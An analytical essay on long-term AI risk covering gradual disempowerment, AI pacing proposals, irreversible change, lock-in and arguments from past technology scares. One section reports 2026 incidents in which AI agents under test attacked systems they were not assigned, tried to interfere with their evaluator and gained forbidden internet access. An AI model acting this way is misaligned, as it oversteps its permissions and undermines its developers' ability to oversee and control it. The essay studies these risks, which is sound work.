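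Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it because customers have money, which mostly comes from their work. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers. If AI did most of the work, that income would by default go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

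People might not notice the change at first. In the milder version, they stay rich through shares or government payments but have less and less say in economic decisions. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until some people can't afford basic necessities.

As with farming, each decision can be sensible for the person who makes it, even though no one chooses the overall result. But Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove a safeguard that every past society has had. Even brutal governments needed soldiers, workers and officials, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government with AI soldiers and workers might survive without meeting those needs.

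Oil offers a rough test of the point about taxes, since some governments rely on oil revenue rather than their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later disputed this, using data that followed individual countries over time. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. So a government that doesn't need its people's labour may neglect them, but this isn't inevitable, and strong institutions established beforehand probably help prevent it.

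The argument also requires AI to replace people across nearly all kinds of work. Earlier machines automated narrower tasks, so people could move to other work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Workers who lose their jobs to AI could still vote to interrupt that progress, and they would have plenty of reason to. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies' growing influence to weaken that reaction, so a lot depends on whether people respond while they still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

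### AI agents outside their authority

In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, failed to maintain operational control of its AI systems, though it is one of the companies best equipped to do so. In July, AI agents it was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that the agents targeted systems they had not been told to attack and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have.

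OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The organisations notified were not necessarily seriously harmed.

These incidents show that a boundary can fail even when specialists built it and expected the agents to stay inside. That is a problem for the assumption that companies will keep control because it is in their interest. The incidents don't show that the agents wanted power or had any lasting plan of their own, but an agent can be dangerous without either if it pursues an assigned goal by forbidden means. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the incidents justify tighter permissions and better monitoring, and that OpenAI could still stop its agents once it noticed.

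### What the pauses could control

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. It paused again after the September incident. During that pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The teams found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October.

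That is some evidence for operational control, because the company looked for weaknesses and found them before an accident exposed them. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had confirmed the repairs. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but had not verified the company's claim that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards.

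Between the two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive made a broader proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI, so that work on safety can catch up. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
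- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Evaluators mainly help with operational control, since they can see whether a company follows its own rules. The other steps are attempts at collective control, and they have gone less well. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Elon Musk endorsed pacing but thought companies were more likely to hold back finished capabilities than to slow research.

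Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House announced dates for carrying it out on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review whether they are complying by that January date.

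The accord could improve operational control if the auditors are independent and can report bad news. It does little for collective control, because the companies still decide what to build and can leave without legal penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

Anthropic went further on its own, announcing on 30 November that it would delay the main initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that the company also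 promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

These are real sacrifices, but the delays are short. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for six weeks would make the time horizon of a company's next model about a fifth shorter than it would otherwise be. Eleven days would make it about 6% shorter. In September, Amodei had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. Makrehchi would count AI systems that improve their own training without human oversight as a sign that the old pattern had broken. That hasn't happened, since Anthropic's people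 still direct the work, but it is closer than it was.

Competition limits how long one company will wait. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, slowing down a little would not be enough.

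Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should set its own pace at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei now agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough. He wants a law under which government agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, he also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

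OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It relies on an agreement among AI developers. As Diario TI notes, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI complains that a company that slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. That is a good reason to have inspectors with legal powers, which Amodei proposes but OpenAI does not. An American law still wouldn't cover Chinese companies, which only the third step of Amodei's proposal addresses.

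## Which past changes could be undone, and could a change made by AI be undone?

The case for slowing AI down is strongest where a mistake would be permanent, because people can try an easily reversible change and undo it if it goes wrong. But few changes are irreversible in every sense. A logging company that fells an ancient forest can regrow timber in 50 years, but not thousand-year-old trees. Anyone who calls a change irreversible should say what people would have to restore, what that would cost, and how soon they would need it, since a change that takes 300 years to undo is permanent for everyone alive when it begins.

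Three different obstacles can prevent a return:

- Loss: the thing is gone and nobody can remake it. New Zealand can't get the moa back, and nothing can restore the people who died in the Americas after 1492.
- Dependence: people could go back in principle, but they now rely on the change so much that returning would cost too much.
- Lock-in: whoever holds power keeps things as they are for a very long time, even if others want to change them.

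### Skills that people lost

Whole societies have lost useful skills, although people often say that nobody can un-invent a technology. Officials in the Mycenaean palaces of Greece and Crete kept accounts in a script called Linear B, which disappeared when the palaces collapsed around 1200 BCE. According to *The Recovery of Literacy*, the next known inscriptions in Greek are alphabetic graffiti on pottery, none of them older than 750 BCE. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Searching for the Historical Homer* also dates the oldest alphabetic inscriptions from Greece to the eighth century BCE, though some scholars think the alphabet arrived earlier.

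Linear B was easy to lose because it served so few people. *Comments on Mycenaean Literacy* (1987) finds no clear sign of personal uses, like the proud or whimsical remarks that later Greeks scratched on pots. More generally, *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* suggests that specialists may add to a society's knowledge but also make it easier to lose. Greeks eventually recovered writing by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the eastern Mediterranean. The old tablets remained unreadable until the architect Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952 and 1953, as History of Information's *Linear B and its Decipherment* recounts.

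Polynesians reached Hawaii, Easter Island and New Zealand on long ocean voyages, but had stopped making most such voyages centuries before Europeans arrived. By the 20th century, Hawaiians no longer knew how to navigate to distant islands without instruments. In 1976, the Polynesian Voyaging Society sailed a replica canoe from Hawaii to Tahiti by traditional methods. Its navigator was Mau Piailug, from the Micronesian island of Satawal, where people had kept up a similar tradition. He later taught Hawaiians to navigate this way.

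Greeks and Hawaiians could both learn from outsiders who still had the skill. Tasmanians had nobody to learn from after rising seas cut them off from Australia, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that they then lost many of their more complicated skills. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones had disappeared from Tasmanian sites slightly earlier. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

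Henrich doubts that Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in their cool, wet climate. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, hunted similar animals in a colder place and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing.

### Henrich's population model

Henrich's model shows how skills could decline without anyone becoming less intelligent. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. With more learners, the best copy is likely to be better. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

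Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. Skill improves only if

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose that 4,000 people share their skills until the sea cuts off 800 of them. Henrich's rough estimate of the pool of learners in Tasmania is also 800. For a simple skill with α/β = 5, a group needs only about 83 learners to keep improving, so the isolated 800 still improve. For a harder skill with α/β = 8, a group needs about 1,670, so the 800 get worse at it, although the original 4,000 would have been improving.

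Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and Henrich's account of Tasmania. They argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference if people learn only from their parents. They also object that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians definitely stopped making. A person could make one by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make.

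In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that the original paper already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, and their parents otherwise, p multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation for Δz. Skills then grow or decline more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless p is zero. Vaesen himself had concluded in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that Henrich's model largely survived changes to its assumptions.

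Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer toolkits. But Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes, and only two found the predicted link. Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies should have counted everyone who exchanged knowledge, including people in neighbouring groups, rather than just the people in each group. Experiments haven't settled the matter either. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants who could study one earlier paper plane made better planes over successive rounds, while those who could study two or four did not.

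The critics have the stronger case about Tasmania, and Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. Their reply supports the model only as an account of how skills can be lost. A clearer example of such a loss comes from north-west Greenland, where an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit, and the survivors no longer made kayaks or bows. They relearned these skills about 40 years later, when Inuit from Baffin Island joined them.

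### Why farmers couldn't go back

Farming was hard to give up for a different reason. Many farmers still knew how to gather wild food, but there were soon too many of them to live on it.

In a hypothetical valley that can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the first hundred farmers can go back to foraging after a bad harvest and lose little. If their numbers grow by 0.1% a year, too slowly for anyone to notice the choice disappearing, they reach 1,000 after about 2,300 years. A return to foraging would then leave nine-tenths of them without food.

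Some small groups went back from farming to foraging. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, descended from Polynesian farmers but lived by foraging because their ancestors' crops would not grow there. Many Cheyenne left farming villages to hunt bison on the Great Plains after they acquired horses. These groups had enough land and game to live this way, but there is not enough for eight billion people to do the same.

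### When waiting is worth it

Irreversibility can make it rational to wait, even for someone who cares only about the average outcome. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently. People who leave a valley wild can still dam it later, but they can't get the same valley back once they've dammed it. Leaving it wild therefore has an extra value, called option value, if they expect to learn more about the consequences.

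Suppose a change would bring a gain of 10 if people make it now and 9 if they make it after a delay. There is a 20% chance that the change is harmful and brings a loss of 100 instead. The delay reveals whether it is harmful, so people who wait can avoid making a harmful change.

- Acting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

Now suppose that people can reverse a harmful change, with a total loss of 1 from the reversal and any damage done before it. Acting now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8, which is more than waiting is worth. Acting now is better than waiting as long as the total loss from a harmful change is below 4.

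The result also depends on how much people learn from the delay.

| Can people reverse the harm? | What the delay reveals | Acting now | Acting after the delay, unless it reveals harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any harm | −12 | 7.2 |
| Yes, at a total cost of 1 | Any harm | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| No | Half of harmful cases | −12 | −2.8 |
| No | Nothing | −12 | −12.8 |

If delaying a change reveals nothing, the delay only reduces the gain, and the best choice is to never make the change. Similarly, a pause in AI training helps little unless developers learn from it.

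Waiting can also lead to losses. Patients may die while they wait for a treatment that AI could have helped to find, or a less careful company may act first. In the original example, acting now would be better than waiting only if these losses exceeded 19.2. People who disagree about pausing AI may agree on this arithmetic but disagree about the chance of harm, what a delay would reveal, or how large the losses from a delay would be.

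### Published weights can't be recalled

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. A developer that publishes the weights cannot make sure that everyone later deletes their copies. Weights can also become public when a developer shares them only with selected people. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

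An AI model's weights are much harder to lose than the skill of making bone tools or writing Linear B. An apprentice imitates a toolmaker imperfectly, but a computer can copy a file exactly, so one surviving copy of the weights is enough to restore the rest.

Companies can withdraw AI models that they run on their own servers, and they often do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, within days of releasing it. But a company can't recall model weights that it has published or that someone has stolen, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it.

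Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it and means users don't depend on one company to keep it running. Published models also become less important as better ones appear. That makes publication a reasonable risk for many models, but a model that can help someone make a pandemic pathogen could still do so after better models came out. Because published weights can't be taken back, a developer that is unsure can first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights later.

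### Depending on AI

Customers may pressure a company into keeping a model that it is able to switch off. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many users objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Businesses could come to depend on AI much more deeply. A firm that has AI agents run its payroll can switch back after a month, because the people who used to do the work are still there. After ten years, those people may have left, younger employees may never have learned the job, and customers may expect prices that the firm can't offer without AI. People took many generations to become this dependent on farming, but businesses could become this dependent on AI within one person's career.

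Firms can preserve their ability to work without AI by having some employees continue to do the work themselves, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand. But this costs money, and a competitor that doesn't do it can charge less. Firms are therefore likely to do too little of it, especially if they expect governments to rescue them when a system that everyone uses fails.

A useful technology can be worth adopting even if people come to depend on it. Few people want to give up farming or electricity, so it hardly matters to them that they can't. Dependence on AI matters most if people discover a serious problem with it after losing the ability to manage without it.

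### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Rulers have often wanted their rule to last forever, and AI might help them achieve this. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers what AI could make possible if it could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Past states fell because foreigners invaded or influenced them, leaders grew old and died, new technologies favoured new values, or their own people rebelled. The paper argues that such AI could remove all of these causes.

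1. Founders could store their goals in AI systems, which could explain how those goals apply to new situations. A written constitution can't do this.
2. Computers could preserve these systems almost perfectly by keeping many copies and correcting any that differ.
3. AI systems that share the founders' goals could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel.
4. If the institution began with unrivalled economic and military power, it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from ever threatening it.

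They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

The second step is well supported. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001% of the time. Storing the copies far apart keeps a local disaster from destroying them all.

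The third step is much less certain, because preserving data perfectly doesn't guarantee that a system will keep the same goals. An AI system has to learn about a changing world to govern it competently, and what it learns may change what it pursues. The paper suggests restarting old copies of the system to judge whether newer ones have drifted. An institution that is still worried could ban certain ideas, or even stop technological progress. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out every source of drift.

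The argument also assumes that someone learns how to give AI systems the intended goals. If nobody does, the authors think that AI systems with other goals would probably end up in charge, and people might not be able to undo that either.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, treats lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

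Past claims of permanence are another reason for doubt. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can answer that it fell because it lost a war, and that a world government with no rivals could not fall that way. That is a fair answer to this example, but their conclusion requires AI to remove every important cause of collapse, including any nobody has thought of. For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of collapse must average less than one in 1.4 million per year, and no one could establish from experience that the risk is that low.

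A regime can be permanent for the people who live under it even if it lasts far less than a million years. A government with a 1% chance of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If AI reduced that risk to 0.1%, the figure would rise to almost 700 years. AI would only have to make the old causes of collapse less common, for instance by replacing soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

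## Does humanity's record of surviving change justify confidence about AI?

People have often predicted disaster from new technologies, and civilisation has survived so far. Many writers infer that it will probably survive AI too, and be better off for it.

### The argument from past scares

Schlott, writing for the Cato Institute in November 2026, grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but calls history a helpful guide. In Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), the technology writer Adam Thierer says technology "has been a friend of humanity". Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists past scares about writing, printing, bicycles, the telegraph, Kodak cameras, radio, television, video games and the internet, and observes that people now live with all nine technologies.

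The best version of the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People have feared nearly every important technology, including many that they now regard as harmless.
2. The fears usually proved wrong or exaggerated. People could easily picture what a machine would destroy, but the benefits came slowly and in places nobody was watching.
3. Life improved enormously. For most of history nearly half of all children died before adulthood, compared with about one in 25 today.
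4. AI seems unprecedented, but so did the others, so people should expect it to turn out well unless they have specific evidence that it won't.

In *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson defends the last step. He points out that most big changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented by some measure, so that alone can't set AI apart. He accepts that each change probably carried some risk of huge losses, but wants concrete reasons to think AI is unusually dangerous.

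If people panic about nearly every technology, safe or not, then panic about AI is little evidence of either danger or safety. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doomsaying recommend examining the pathways to catastrophe instead. They expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit, but warn that software could do terrible damage without being autonomous.

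### Were the fears wrong?

Dossier mentions a 1941 study that found most of the children surveyed were addicted to crime dramas. The paediatrician Mary Preston published it in *The Journal of Pediatrics* after studying hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Few doctors would accept her diagnosis now, but she was worried about children's health rather than the survival of civilisation.

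The camera scare is a weaker example of a foolish fear. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis cited "instantaneous photographs" in arguing for a legal right to privacy, and in 1903 New York banned the use of people's pictures in advertising without their consent. People came to tolerate cameras partly because worried people had restricted how others could use them. When a warning leads to precautions that work, the warning can look mistaken afterwards.

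Dossier says that the number of bank tellers rose for decades after cash machines arrived, but its example stops too early. In the United States, the number rose until about 2010 and has since fallen by about a third, as customers moved to banking online and on their phones.

Lists of past panics also leave out the warnings that proved right, so they can't show how often warnings about technology are mistaken. In 1925, for example, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison people in cities. Companies sold leaded petrol anyway, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

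Forecasters can also miss important harms. In ConnectSafely's *They Built What?!*, an internet-safety writer looks back at his 1994 guide for parents. He concentrated on dangers that turned out to be rare and wrote nothing about cyberbullying or obsessive use. His record is a reason to be sceptical of specific predictions of harm, but not a reason to think new technologies are harmless.

Most fears on these lists were also much smaller than the fear that AI could kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen, writing for a16z, his venture capital firm, claims that every important technology has convinced people that it would destroy the world, society, or both. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) disputes this, although it is sceptical of predictions of doom. It finds no popular fear during the early Industrial Revolution that technology would end civilisation. Even after the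 1860s, it finds only one faint parallel, a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. Predictions of technological apocalypse became common much later, with nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation. These later fears are a better comparison for the fear of AI, but there are far fewer of them than of the smaller fears.

### What six good outcomes are worth

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for judging how much a run of good outcomes should reassure people. His rule of succession assumes that every case has the same unknown probability p of going well, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. After s good outcomes in n cases, the probability that the next one goes well is

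(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Suppose that all six source cases, from the dispersal to industrialisation, turned out well, and that each had the same independent chance p of doing so. The chance of six good outcomes in a row is then p⁶, so high values of p are more credible than low ones. Weighting each value of p from 0 to 1 by p⁶ gives an average of (1/8) ÷ (1/7), or 7/8, which leaves a 1 in 8 chance that the next transition goes badly.

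| How to score the record | Good outcomes | Chance that the next is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The six source cases, all good | 6 of 6 | 1 in 8 |
| The same six, but ocean voyaging was bad because of what followed in the Americas | 5 of 6 | 1 in 4 |
| Dossier's nine technologies, all good | 9 of 9 | 1 in 11 |
| A hundred inventions, all good | 100 of 100 | 1 in 102 |

None of these estimates is a forecast for AI. Adding bicycles and cameras to the list lowers the estimated risk, but the lower figure applies to AI only if AI is as likely to go well as those inventions were. The estimates also depend on the rule's starting assumption, which is that disaster is as likely as not before any cases are counted.

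Six cases can't prove much. Even if every transition had a 30% chance of going badly, six in a row would still go well about 12% of the time.

### The anthropic shadow

Survival is harder to interpret as evidence if a bad outcome means human extinction. Anyone who counts past human extinctions will find none, however dangerous the past was, because an extinction would have left nobody to count it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers.

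*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this idea mainly to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. In its simplest model, a disaster happens in some period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. The paper's example uses P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1.

Imagine 1,000 planets like the earth. The disaster strikes 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those. Nothing happens on the other 500. People are therefore still alive on 550 planets, and on 50 of these, or one in 11, they find a disaster in their past. The real probability was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. In general, the share of survivors who find a disaster in their past is

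PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

This share approaches zero as Q does, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the past that such events hide.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the observed frequency of past disasters is a good guide to the risk when the record is long. He accepts that survivors on a dangerous planet tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true risk would predict. But people rarely survive for long on dangerous planets, so a long history is itself evidence that a planet is fairly safe. He argues that these two effects cancel out over a long record.

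For example, suppose people find one disaster in 11 periods of history and want to know whether the chance of a disaster in each period is one in two or one in 11. Q is still 0.1. Out of a million planets of each kind, about 540 of the dangerous ones and 38,600 of the safer ones would have exactly one disaster and survive it. If the two kinds were equally common, these people should bet on the safer kind at odds of about 72 to 1.

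The dispute is over whether people can treat their own survival as evidence about the risks they faced. Thomas compares two studies of diet. If a researcher goes looking for 100-year-olds who eat Mediterranean food, their long lives are not evidence for the diet, because he would have found some whether or not it helped. If he instead picks ten young people at random from those who eat the diet, and all ten reach 100, that is good evidence for it. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity like the first group, because only survivors can examine their own record of survival.

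Thomas replies with an imaginary Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She would see Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. A person on Earth can know everything she knows. The only difference is that he is the earthling and she is the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate of risk. He expects some philosophers to disagree, because they hold different views about what people can learn from their own existence.

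Thomas has the better argument. Humanity's survival is still evidence about the risks it faced, even though people couldn't have observed a different outcome. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that each past transition had a 1% chance of ending humanity or that each had a 30% chance. If survival counts as evidence, surviving six transitions lowers the probability of the 30% view from 50% to about 11%. If it doesn't, the probability stays at 50%.

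### Surviving a different danger

Even on Thomas's view, survival is evidence only about the dangers that people faced. Most past transitions could not have ended humanity. At worst, printing could plausibly have intensified wars and persecution, and farming spread so slowly that a disaster in one region would have left people alive elsewhere. Humanity's survival of these changes is almost no evidence about whether it would survive a technology that could harm everyone at once.

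The record for natural dangers is much longer. Thomas discusses an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, based on the roughly 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. Thomas finds that selection effects don't weaken this result. But the result covers only natural hazards, and he says people have little evidence when a catastrophe would come from a new technology.

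Matthew Barnett, who disputed Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, makes a similar inference from survival. He puts the chance that all intelligent life on earth dies out this century at around 1%, partly because complex life has been resilient for hundreds of millions of years. The threats it survived were mostly asteroids, eruptions and changes in climate. His estimate is also for intelligent life rather than for humans, so a future in which only AI survives may not count as extinction.

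Nuclear weapons are a more relevant test. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* discusses a New York Times editorial of September 2026 that was encouraged by humanity's success in avoiding nuclear catastrophe. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If each year counts as a separate trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 83 chance of use in the next year and about a 38% chance of at least one use in the next 50. The calculation leaves out everything known about governments and weapons, but it shows that 81 years without nuclear use in war are compatible with a serious risk.

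The count also doesn't distinguish safe years from years when disaster was narrowly avoided. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were coming, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Near misses like this are better evidence about the danger than another year of survival.

Prospect adds that people must grasp a danger before they will show restraint, and that the danger of AI is harder to grasp because it has no equivalent of the mushroom cloud. It cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people could now cause far more destruction than they could imagine.

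### Who paid for farming and industrialisation

Whether life improved also depends on whose life one looks at, and when. Early farmers often seem to have been less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. Some of the evidence comes from skeletons. Illness or hunger in childhood can leave grooves in tooth enamel, anaemia can make parts of the skull porous, and badly nourished children tend to become shorter adults.

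George Armelagos and colleagues compared skeletons at Dickson Mounds in Illinois from before and after people there came to depend on maize, about 800 to 900 years ago. Enamel defects became nearly 50% more common. Signs of anaemia rose about fourfold, and bone damage from infection about threefold.

Height is harder to compare, because farmers who moved into a region could have been genetically shorter than the people they replaced. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues accounted for this by using both skeletons and DNA from 167 ancient Europeans. After adjusting for genetic differences, they found that early farmers were on average 3.8 cm shorter than earlier hunter-gatherers, though the statistical evidence was not very strong.

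Skeletal evidence also has a selection effect, which James Wood and colleagues called the osteological paradox in 1992. Someone who dies quickly of an infection may leave unmarked bones, while someone who lives with it for years has time to develop bone damage. More damaged skeletons could therefore mean that more people were surviving disease. This is a reason for caution about any one measure, but it is less likely to explain why several measures worsened in many places. Farming supported far more people than foraging, but in many places their health was probably worse, and their descendants could not all go back to foraging.

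Industrialisation eventually made British workers much richer, but most of them waited a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) how output and wages changed.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen argues that the new machinery and factories required heavy investment, so profits took a larger share of national income. Once enough capital had built up, wages began to rise with productivity. Other historians, notably Gregory Clark, use different price data and find that wages recovered earlier. But some groups undoubtedly lost, including handloom weavers, whose earnings fell by more than half in the early 19th century as too many workers and then power looms drove down the price of their work.

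Sixty years is longer than most working lives, so a weaver who feared the machines in 1805 was right about his own future, even though his great-grandchildren would be better off. A Washington Times columnist (2026) who wants people to accept AI concedes that progress has always brought such disparities. British wages recovered partly because employers still needed workers to run the new machinery, but employers may not need workers to run advanced AI.

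### The hunter-gatherer argument

People today can approve of farming partly because they descend from those who survived the transition to it. Barnett uses this approval in an argument about AI in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, online by February 2026. He argues that major technologies have always destroyed what people thought of as the world. Farming was an existential risk to hunter-gatherers, and it brought war, slavery and the replacement of whole populations. Barnett is glad that his ancestors made this trade and would accept a similar one for AI. He expects humans and AI to live together peacefully, and says that human extinction would be very bad but not the end of everything valuable.

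The historical part of Barnett's post is right that farming ended many societies, but calling this a trade is misleading. Readers objected that the first farmers expected to get food, not to start a process that would destroy their way of life, and that most hunter-gatherers never agreed to it. Barnett accepted that early farmers had less insight. He answered that most people today aren't developing AI either, which makes the comparison closer but also more worrying.

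The bigger difference is that hunter-gatherers could join the farmers, while people can't join AI systems in the same way. In some regions hunter-gatherers learned to farm, and they had children with farmers, so many Europeans descend from both. Other humans also survived when one hunter-gatherer society disappeared, but human extinction would leave no survivors.

Barnett makes the moral claim that loyalty to the human species may one day look as narrow as loyalty to a single tribe. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls the attempt to favour human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. Hanson similarly regards AI systems as humanity's descendants, because people train them on human writing, and thinks they are unlikely to kill their ancestors.

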